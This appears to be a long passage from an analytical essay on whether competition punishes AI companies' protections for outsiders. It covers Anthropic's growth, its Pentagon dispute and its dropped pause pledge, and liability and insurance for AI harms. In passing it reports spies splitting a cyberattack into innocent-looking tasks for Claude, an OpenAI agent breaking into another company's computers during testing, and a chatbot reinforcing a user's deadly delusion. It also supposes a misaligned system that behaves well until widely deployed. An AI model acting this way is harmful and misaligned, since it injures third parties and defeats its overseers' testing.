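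In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, which the attackers had split into innocent-looking tasks.

Anthropic's valuation did not fall. Five days later, Microsoft and Nvidia announced they would invest up to $15 billion in the company, reportedly at a valuation of about $350 billion, nearly twice September's. They must have negotiated most of the deal before Anthropic's disclosure, but they went ahead anyway. In February 2026 other investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The penalties were mild for a company whose product had helped foreign spies. A House committee asked its chief executive to testify, and some security researchers accused it of exaggerating for publicity.

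This case is a weak test of the general claim, though. The culprits were foreign spies, and the report also advertised how capable Claude was. Anthropic argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence, and it benefits if customers believe that. A company that had to admit leaking its customers' files could expect a worse reception. Companies also choose what to disclose. If they hide the incidents that would hurt them most, the ones they publish will do little damage to their reputations, even if disclosing the others would have done a lot.

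Outsiders lose a good deal when companies keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues rely partly on AI companies' own security analyses for evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. The Takshashila Institution favours a proposal in India's AI guidelines for a database to which companies could report incidents without fear of penalties. That would probably bring in more reports, but if they stayed confidential, advertisers and customers couldn't react to them. Compulsory public reporting would preserve the pressure from advertisers and customers and remove the advantage of staying silent, provided that regulators could catch companies that failed to report.

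## Whether the growth of safety-branded laboratories refutes the argument

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has always presented itself as unusually serious about safety. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion or more by the end of July 2026. Its valuation also kept rising after it admitted that spies had misused Claude, though not as fast as its sales. If competition penalizes protections for outsiders, one might have expected such a company to fall behind.

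### Anthropic's revenue

The $1 billion figure comes from the company, and the $65 billion figure comes from an unnamed source whom Reuters cited in August 2026. Annualized figures can also be inflated, because a company can pick a good month and multiply by 12. The prospectus Anthropic published in October, before selling shares to the public, is more reliable because investors can sue over false statements in it.

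| Period | Revenue | Annualized | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | – | About $1 billion | Company statement |
| All of 2025 | $4.59 billion | – | Prospectus |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $19 billion | Prospectus |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | Prospectus |
| End of July 2026 | – | Over $65 billion | Unnamed source |
| July–September 2026 | $16.95 billion | $68 billion | Amended prospectus |

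Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) gives the figures for the first two quarters of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives the totals for 2025 and for the first nine months of 2026. The third-quarter figure is the nine-month total minus the first two quarters. The unnamed source was probably about right. Growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to about 46% in the third.

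Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock market listing, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors evidently expect large profits, but that doesn't show why customers buy Claude.

Revenue is also a weaker measure of customers' choices than a count of customers would be. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage charges. If a bank's coding agents do ten times as much work, Anthropic's revenue from the bank rises about tenfold, although the bank chose its vendor only once. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test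 Subjects*.

### What customers were buying

In January 2026 the venture capital firm a16z published *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 senior executives at large companies. It found that 44% of the companies had Anthropic's models in production, meaning everyday use rather than trials, compared with 78% for OpenAI's. Anthropic had gained more since May 2025 than any other leading developer. It led in software development and data analysis, where executives consistently said they had adopted the models because their abilities were improving rapidly.

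Anthropic's customers also wanted its best models. About 75% of them had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, far more than used its older, cheaper models. If they had chosen Anthropic mainly for its principles, an older Claude model would have served them nearly as well.

a16z invests in OpenAI, and the sample wasn't random. It also excluded AI coding start-ups, so it may understate how much Anthropic depends on programming. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, had published nearly opposite results in December. It estimated that Anthropic took 40% of companies' spending on language models and OpenAI 27%, according to VentureBeat, whereas a16z gave OpenAI about 56%. Each investor found its own company in the lead. But they agree that Anthropic was ahead in coding, where Menlo put its share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%.

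VentureBeat argues that businesses chose Claude because it was more predictable than its rivals, not because it was cleverer. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, found that Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". An engineering director at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which gave Claude to 2,500 developers, said Anthropic had emphasized safety and security more than other AI companies had.

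These customers seem to have paid for safety that protects themselves. A software company doesn't want an assistant that misleads its programmers or leaves security holes in its code. VentureBeat describes GitLab's comment as safety language about reliability. Neither customer mentioned refusals to help criminals or spies. Such articles are also most likely to quote satisfied customers, so these statements can't show how many others left because Claude refused too much.

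There are also explanations that have less to do with safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. According to the prospectus, people who liked using Claude on their own pressed their employers to adopt it. They may have liked its conversational manner, the code it wrote or its principles.

Market share can also hide the cost of refusals. In a16z's survey, 81% of companies used or were testing at least three model families. When Claude refuses a request, an engineer at such a company can send it to another vendor's model. Anthropic loses the fee for that request but keeps the customer, so the number of companies using Claude stays the same.

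### How to measure the effect of protections for outsiders

An AI company could measure the effect directly by giving a stricter misuse filter to a random group of customers, leaving the others with the usual one, and comparing renewal rates. It would need about 14,750 customers in each group to detect a fall in renewals from 90% to 89%, by the standard of evidence used earlier for error rates. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, so the experiment is feasible. The company could also tell half of each group that the filter protects strangers, to see whether knowing this makes customers more willing to put up with it.

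Anthropic may have run such tests, but if so it hasn't published the results. The next best evidence is a sudden change in a company's protections for outsiders while the product stays the same. Anthropic's data retention rule for Fable 5 nearly provided this. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that the company exempted the latest version of Opus, a weaker model. A jump in customers' spending on Fable relative to Opus after Anthropic suspended the rule in September would suggest how much revenue the rule had cost. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the same day, so even the company might struggle to separate the two effects.

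### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is another test of the argument because a large customer openly objected to limits that protect third parties.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept this language. Anthropic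 refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that the company said AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

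The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers. He argued that if they couldn't use Claude for their work, it was a risk to the supply chain (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The limits Michael described were much wider than the two that Anthropic says it insisted on. A ban on weapons development would burden far more of the department's work than a ban on weapons that fire by themselves.

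An ordinary customer who dislikes a product's limits buys another product. The Pentagon also barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The supply chain risk label normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

### Two courts, two statutes

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in the federal district court in San Francisco, arguing among other things that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had skipped the procedure that Congress requires (Beck (2026), in *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The same day, it asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the Pentagon's determination. It needed both cases because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

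Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August, finding that the designation violated the company's constitutional right to free speech. She also blocked Trump's ban across the government. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

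On 25 September the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the two decisions can stand together because the laws define supply chain risk differently. The law in Lin's case concerns the danger that an "adversary" may compromise a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it, so the Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. The majority wrote that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

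On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). The court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, so Morse expects it to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have decided yet.

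For now, the surviving ban is narrower than the one Trump and Hegseth announced. It covers the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. A company that builds aircraft for the air force can generally still use Claude in its unrelated commercial business, though it may have to document that the two are separate.

### When a refusal counts as a breakdown

The appeals court accepted that limits meant to protect outsiders could make Claude unreliable for its buyer. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. The court also thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary. Mondaq points out that this reasoning applies even if Anthropic has no control over Claude after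 delivery, because the training itself could cause the refusal.

This supports the premise that protecting outsiders lowers a product's value to the buyer, and it adds a drawback that the earlier examples left out. A misuse filter hinders an honest chemist when it stops her, but it can burden a general even if it never stops him, because he can't be sure that it won't and has to keep a second system ready. Police forces, security companies and other customers whose work sometimes resembles misuse might reason the same way.

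However, the court didn't find that Claude had ever failed in an operation. It asked only whether the department had enough support for its fear, and judges usually defer to the military on such questions. According to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed. This suggests that the Pentagon found the model useful enough to accept the risk of a refusal.

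Both sides also claimed to be protecting the military from an unreliable weapon. Anthropic feared that an autonomous weapon would attack the wrong target, such as civilians or the army's own soldiers, while the Pentagon feared that it wouldn't work when needed. The limit on autonomous weapons therefore partly protects the buyer, whether or not the buyer wants it, while the limit on surveillance rests entirely on the rights of outsiders.

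Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has tested that estimate. Its original Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, so most of the loss would have to come from other customers. The prospectus warns that some customers may delay or forgo purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation.

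### Consumers and rival contracts

Hours after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Many ChatGPT users said they were leaving on ethical or political grounds. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, reportedly overtaking ChatGPT for the first time, and Anthropic announced record daily sign-ups. *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* (Andrews, 2026), published on 11 March, reports that Claude's free users had grown by more than 60% since January and that its paying subscribers had more than doubled during the year.

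The customers who switched to Claude after the refusal are the best evidence that some buyers will reward protections for outsiders. The product had not changed, and few of them can have expected the Pentagon to track them personally. They had just learned that its developer would give up a contract over surveillance and weapons. In the market-share model, such customers give the constraint a positive b.

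It is less clear how much of the growth they explain. Anthropic counted from January, weeks before the dispute became news, and it ran advertisements during the Super Bowl in early February. An app's store rank depends on recent downloads, so a burst of curiosity can put it at the top. Nobody seems to have published good figures on how many new users stayed. Claude's free plan had tighter limits than ChatGPT's, so some may have gone back.

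Consumer spending also can't account for most of Anthropic's revenue. Consumers mainly pay by subscription, and all subscriptions, including business ones, brought in at most a fifth of sales in the first half of the year, because usage charges made up 80%.

OpenAI's contract let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but the company said it had kept the same prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. To enforce them, it relied on existing law, running the models only in the cloud, and its own staff and safety software. After a few days of criticism, it added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. xAI had already accepted all lawful uses.

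The public can't easily tell how much weaker OpenAI's protections are than those Anthropic wanted. A limit that refers to existing law gives people little protection from surveillance that the law permits, such as buying their location records from data brokers. But if OpenAI enforces its limits strictly, they might prevent nearly as much harm as Anthropic's would. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier claiming the right to decide when they apply.

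Whatever the terms, one vendor can't easily restrain a government that can buy similar help from others. But OpenAI's hurried revision of its contract suggests that Anthropic's refusal had some effect by encouraging other companies to ask for limits.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic weakened a different protection for outsiders. Since 2023, its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic had no significant lead over its competitors.

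Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace. The developer that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. The new policy distinguishes what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic to regular public reports on risk.

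Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge is close to what the argument predicts. The pledge mainly protected people who pay Anthropic nothing, keeping it might have let rivals get ahead, and Anthropic cited those rivals when explaining its decision. Its reasoning may still be right, because a pause by one company would do outsiders little good if others would create the same danger a few months later. But every company in the race can reason this way, so the danger remains even if they are all sincere.

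Anthropic has since delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft. It disclosed the delay in its prospectus, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports. A thief could use the model without safeguards, so the delay protected outsiders, but it also protected the company's most valuable property. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

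A pause can cost far more than a lost contract. If a month's delay in training pushed back all of Anthropic's later revenue by a month, it would reduce revenue by about 12% at the third quarter's growth rate, or $2 billion in a quarter of that size. The cost would probably be smaller, since existing models would keep selling. Still, the difference in cost may help explain why Anthropic kept two limits that mattered to one customer and gave up a pledge that could have slowed the whole business. Anthropic may not have expected the dispute to cost billions when it refused Hegseth's terms.

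Anthropic's structure should make it easier to keep unprofitable protections. Zvi Mowshowitz explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so new shareholders can't outvote them on those matters. The company also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. But it has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, while many of its customers have made no long-term commitment. It therefore can't let sales stagnate for long, whatever its founders believe. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, although he notes that Anthropic uses the document to present itself to investors as being as normal as possible.

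### Explaining the growth

The growth would refute the argument if Anthropic's protections for outsiders had caused it, or had cost the company nothing. The people who switched in March show that these protections can attract customers. But the a16z survey suggests that coding ability drove the growth, and the customers who praised Claude's safety meant that it was safe for them. Some customers, including the Pentagon, clearly did object to being restricted in order to protect outsiders.

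Anthropic is also only one company. If a dozen developers had adopted strict limits and eleven had gone out of business, the survivor might still look like proof that strict limits are good for business. Nobody has compared the growth of strict and lenient AI companies of similar ability, and there may be too few for a useful comparison.

Bundling explains part of the growth, since customers who want an honest, predictable assistant may get Anthropic's protections for outsiders along with it. But Anthropic can sell the assistant without some of those protections. It sells Mythos with fewer filters than Fable, and it relaxed its terms for national security customers. The protections that are hardest to remove also caused trouble with the Pentagon, whose case relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude.

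The simplest explanation is that Claude's abilities outweighed any sales lost to its limits. Suppose that protecting outsiders reduced Anthropic's growth by three percentage points a quarter, as the misuse filter did in the market-share model. Without that reduction, revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would have been about $11.95 billion instead of $11.6 billion. No one could detect that $350 million difference in a company whose sales had more than doubled in three months. Yet in the model, the same reduction steadily shrank the filtered product's market share.

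Safety commitments may also make a laboratory's models more capable by helping it recruit. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September, with more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, so a few hundred excellent researchers could make a large difference. If some of them chose Anthropic because it protects outsiders, those protections improve the model and attract customers who have never thought about them. A rival that copied Claude's features but dropped the protections would then find it harder to recruit the people who built Claude. This would be an exception to the argument, but it depends on researchers continuing to believe that the company is sincere about protecting outsiders.

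If the ability of Anthropic's models has been hiding the commercial cost of its protections, the company would be expected to loosen them when its models lose their lead. Something like this happened in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI had a strong new model and Anthropic suspended its data retention rule and narrowed Fable's filters, but Anthropic also had better reasons for both changes. It kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons throughout, although by then it had fought for them in two courts, and dropping them would have embarrassed the company without necessarily winning back the Pentagon.

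## Liability and insurance for harm to outsiders

A company that protects outsiders voluntarily can also stop, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Liability makes stopping more expensive. If victims can sue for their losses, a seller that drops a safeguard no longer pays for it but takes on some of the cost of the harm.

Outsiders need liability rules and insurance more than buyers do. A bank can negotiate contract terms for what happens if a vendor's model leaks client data, and can choose not to buy if the vendor refuses. If a scammer uses the same model to steal someone's savings, the victim has no contract with the vendor and depends on tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs other than broken contracts.

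Suppose a product does $10 million of harm to outsiders. Victims can trace half of the harm to the seller, and half of those claims succeed in full. The seller then pays $2.5 million, so it takes into account only 25% of the harm, slightly less than the 30% at which the misuse filter in the earlier example broke even. To make the seller take all of the harm into account, courts would have to award each successful victim four times their loss. American courts can add punitive damages to compensation, but generally only for outrageous or reckless conduct.

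### Negligence and strict liability

A company that causes harm pays under negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today.

Strict liability looks like the better way to make a company account for outsiders' losses, because it covers all the harm. Under negligence, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for accidents that still happen, so it may release more than it should. The law professor Gabriel Weil adds that a court can't fault a developer for failing to prevent behaviour that nobody knows how to predict. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model that unpredictable can itself be careless, and that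 juries would have little sympathy for a company that used this excuse.

His main objection to strict liability is that it charges a company for the harm it does to outsiders but doesn't credit it for the benefits. Suppose, using invented figures, that answering some security questions earns a developer $2 million, saves outsiders $6 million by getting flaws repaired, and costs other outsiders $4 million when criminals ask. Society gains $4 million if the model answers. But under strict liability the developer loses $2 million by answering, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court that weighed the benefits would find the answers reasonable, and the developer would owe nothing.

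Weil would keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits instead. But a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's decision about whether to let the model answer, because the developer would receive the money either way. The government would have to pay for particular kinds of answers, and it is hard to imagine a legislature designing such a scheme.

For the worst failures, the two rules could be nearly the same. If a chatbot confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he kills her, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour alone. Her family would not need to find an expert to testify against the developer. Finding one may be difficult because many experts used to work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

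Negligence law generally covers physical injury and property damage, but it covers financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty to cover AI conduct that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

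### Developers and operators

The company that builds an AI system often isn't the one that uses it, so the law also has to decide which of them pays. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this choice for professionals who rely on AI advice.

Take a doctor who asks an AI system whether to operate. Surgery is worth $4,000 to her, but it goes wrong for 30% of patients, which costs the patient $20,000 and costs her $4,000 in reputation. The AI's information is sound 60% of the time. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is right only half the time, by luck. For $200 the doctor can check the advice, which exposes 80% of hallucinations. (Most of these figures scale up one of the paper's own illustrations.)

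When the AI recommends surgery, the chance of harm is about 10%. If the doctor is liable, she expects to gain about $1,700 by operating without checking and about $2,300 by checking first, so she checks. If the developer is liable instead, she expects to gain about $3,600 by operating without checking, and checking would only reduce that, so she doesn't check. The patient's expected loss is then about $1,900 instead of $400.

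Making the operator liable gives it the right incentives to choose an activity and to check the AI, provided that it can pay the damages in full. But operator liability gives the developer no reason to improve the system's accuracy, because the doctors who buy the system can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy and so won't pay more for it. If they could see it, operator liability would give the developer the right incentive too, so independent tests of accuracy could protect patients as well as doctors.

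Developer liability encourages investment in accuracy, though less than would be ideal. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. In the example, checking is no longer worth $200 once the AI's information is sound about 89% of the time. Beyond that point even a liable doctor wouldn't check, so making the developer liable is better because it encourages further improvement. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the operator checked the advice, but operators then check too often, just to escape liability.

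A scammer who misuses a chatbot usually can't compensate his victims. Earlier economic research on product liability suggests making the manufacturer pay any damages the user can't, which would give AI developers a reason to keep their misuse filters. When an agent breaks into another company's computers during testing, as OpenAI's did, the developer is also the operator.

### Losses too large to pay

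A company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $800 billion that causes $5 trillion of harm can pay for at most 16% of it. Some victims go unpaid, and the company takes too little care beforehand because any harm beyond $800 billion costs it nothing extra. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes this worse. Suppose the firm can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $8 billion in either case, so it chooses the more dangerous release even if the extra profit is tiny. Under negligence, the firm avoids that expected $8 billion by choosing the safer release, if a court would accept that release as reasonable care.

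But this advantage can be limited. In another of his examples, a company with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected payment if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
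| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society. Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic one, which costs it $60 million in total, including the expected payment. Under negligence, if courts require the advanced regime, the company adopts it because it costs $50 million, less than the $60 million total for the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, the company would rather be negligent and risk bankruptcy than spend $200 million, so the stricter standard would lead it to take less care than if courts required the advanced regime.

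Some companies limit what victims can collect by splitting up their assets. Owners of oil tankers often put each ship in a separate corporation, and an AI developer could put a risky product in a subsidiary. A company that already faces ruinous claims may take larger risks, since only a very large profit could save it.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that decides how novel to make an algorithm. Novelty makes the algorithm more useful but its side effects harder to predict. With N users, the developer chooses the novelty ℓ that maximizes

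[u(ℓ) − σ²(ℓ)]N² − f(ℓ)

where u is usefulness, σ² measures the uncertainty about side effects, and f is the cost of development. The developer counts only the side effects that it suffers itself. Society would also count those on all N households, which replaces σ² with (N + 1)σ², so the developer chooses too much novelty.

Making the developer liable for all the harm reaches the social optimum, but only without limited liability, which caps what a company's owners can lose. With a cap, the developer ignores part of the worst outcomes. Requiring official approval before release isn't enough by itself. Guerreiro and colleagues find that combining liability with compulsory tests on a small group of users comes close to the optimum if testing is cheap. However, they assume that tests reveal every side effect. In practice, a misaligned system that behaved well until it was widely used would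 pass the tests.

### Causation, crime and unwelcome evidence

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the company's carelessness caused the harm. If a developer skipped some safety tests, the victim may have to prove that those tests would have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it. Courts sometimes relax such requirements when they would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In 1980 California's highest court let women who had been harmed before birth by the drug DES sue its manufacturers, even though they couldn't tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. Each manufacturer could have to pay according to its market share.

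Courts could in theory divide the damages from AI-written scams among developers by market share, as they did with makers of the drug DES. But DES pills were all alike, whereas AI developers take different precautions against fraud, so this approach would make careful developers pay for the carelessness of others.

Misuse cases are harder still, because a criminal comes between the developer and the victim. American courts have often refused to hold sellers of ordinary goods liable for what their customers do, ruling, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether a buyer has a driving licence. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be absurd to hold a developer liable because its model taught programming so well that a novice learned to rob a crypto wallet. He also rejects complete immunity, and would hold a developer liable if it guarded a dangerous model so poorly that someone stole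 it. The law between these cases is unsettled, so liability is least certain for misuse refusals, even though they are the constraints that need it most.

The threat of lawsuits can also discourage a company from investigating its own products. Testing that reveals a danger may be evidence of diligence, but it is also evidence that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. A developer that offers a model online can keep logs that help victims prove their case, but it wouldn't have these logs if it published the weights instead. Fear of liability might therefore lead it to publish the weights, which is the riskier choice. Strict liability would make this more tempting, because the developer couldn't defend itself by showing that it had chosen the safer release.

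Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies on AI companies to discover the risks of their own models. He suggests higher damages for companies that cause harm after failing to investigate or to hire independent auditors, but he doubts that any change to liability would be enough without regulation.

Audit duties such as those in Illinois SB 315 make it harder for a developer to avoid bad news by not looking for it, because someone else has to look. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These records can also help a court decide whether a developer was careful.

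Meeting an industry standard is now evidence that a company took care, but a jury can still decide that it wasn't enough. Some people would go further and automatically protect a company from liability if it meets the standard. This would make legal costs more predictable, but it would also give the industry a strong reason to write an easy standard.

### The law in Europe and America

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A claimant doesn't have to be the buyer, so a passer-by injured by a faulty delivery robot can claim. A court can presume a defect if the evidence suggests one is likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

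Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy. Someone who loses her savings to an AI-written scam therefore gets nothing under it, and neither does a company hacked by an AI agent. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm, but courts have yet to decide when following a criminal's instructions makes a model defective.

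A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped more of these victims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, including claims against operators and claims for harm that the product directive leaves out. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whom the product directive doesn't cover must now rely on each country's ordinary law.

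American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the suits over chatbots and suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot was a product. Even if other courts agree, product liability wouldn't cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test, because it covers only what a company sells or distributes. The victims of OpenAI's July break-in would therefore have to rely on negligence or on laws against hacking.

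Two suits may do more to establish what developers owe to outsiders, because both concern harm from other people's use of a chatbot. The estate of the Connecticut woman whose son killed her is suing OpenAI, and the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualized images that Grok made of her.

Legislators have paid more attention to users than to outsiders. The recent bills that Ramakrishnan lists mostly respond to harms such as suicides after conversations with chatbots. Proposals in Michigan and Florida, for example, would let minors harmed by companion chatbots sue. California has adopted a broader law, AB 316, that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability principles.

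### How insurance could reduce risk

Insurance turns a rare, large loss into a regular bill. Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of owing outsiders $1 billion. An insurer would charge at least $10 million a year to cover it. If a safeguard halves the risk and the insurer can verify this, the premium could fall by $5 million a year, so the company would save money even in years without an accident. Insurers also see claims from many companies, so they may learn which safeguards work.

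But insurance can only strengthen liability that already exists, because an insurer cares about what its customer would legally owe. If victims can't trace the harm, or the law gives them no claim, the insurer has no reason to lower the premium for a safeguard that would protect them.

Insurance can weaken liability through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays. Insurers counter this with deductibles, inspections and higher prices for careless customers. Competition may limit how strict they are, as it can with auditors. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent, because insurers have long struggled to determine which precautions prevent break-ins.

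### Exclusions and new policies

Some insurers have been trying to avoid AI risk. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

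If an insurance policy excludes harm caused by AI, the business using the AI has to pay for that harm itself. A large business may respond by demanding safer models or a promise of compensation from its vendor. A small one may go bankrupt after an accident, leaving its victims with nothing.

Other insurers are selling cover designed for AI, some of which pays for the buyer's own losses. Munich Re, for example, has for years insured companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised. Such cover gives the insurer a reason to reward accuracy, but not to reward a system for refusing to help a fraudster.

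Liability insurance pays when the insured company harms someone else. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers claims from customers and other people harmed by a faulty AI tool. The policy pays only if the tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85%. It therefore does not cover people harmed by a tool that works as expected.

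The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure AI agents, ties its cover to an audit standard called AIUC-1. Much of the standard deals with problems that business customers would want prevented anyway, such as data leaks, hallucinations and hijacking, but a section on harm to society covers misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it had obtained insurance after passing an AIUC-1 audit. Customers may ask for the certificate to protect themselves and so also pay for some protection of outsiders, as car buyers did because of Euro NCAP's combined rating.

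### Losses that insurers can't pool

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $1 million AI accident each year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the businesses use the same model and a single fault would cause all the accidents at once, the expected payout is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. It would have to hold far more money in reserve, so it would charge more or refuse to insure them.

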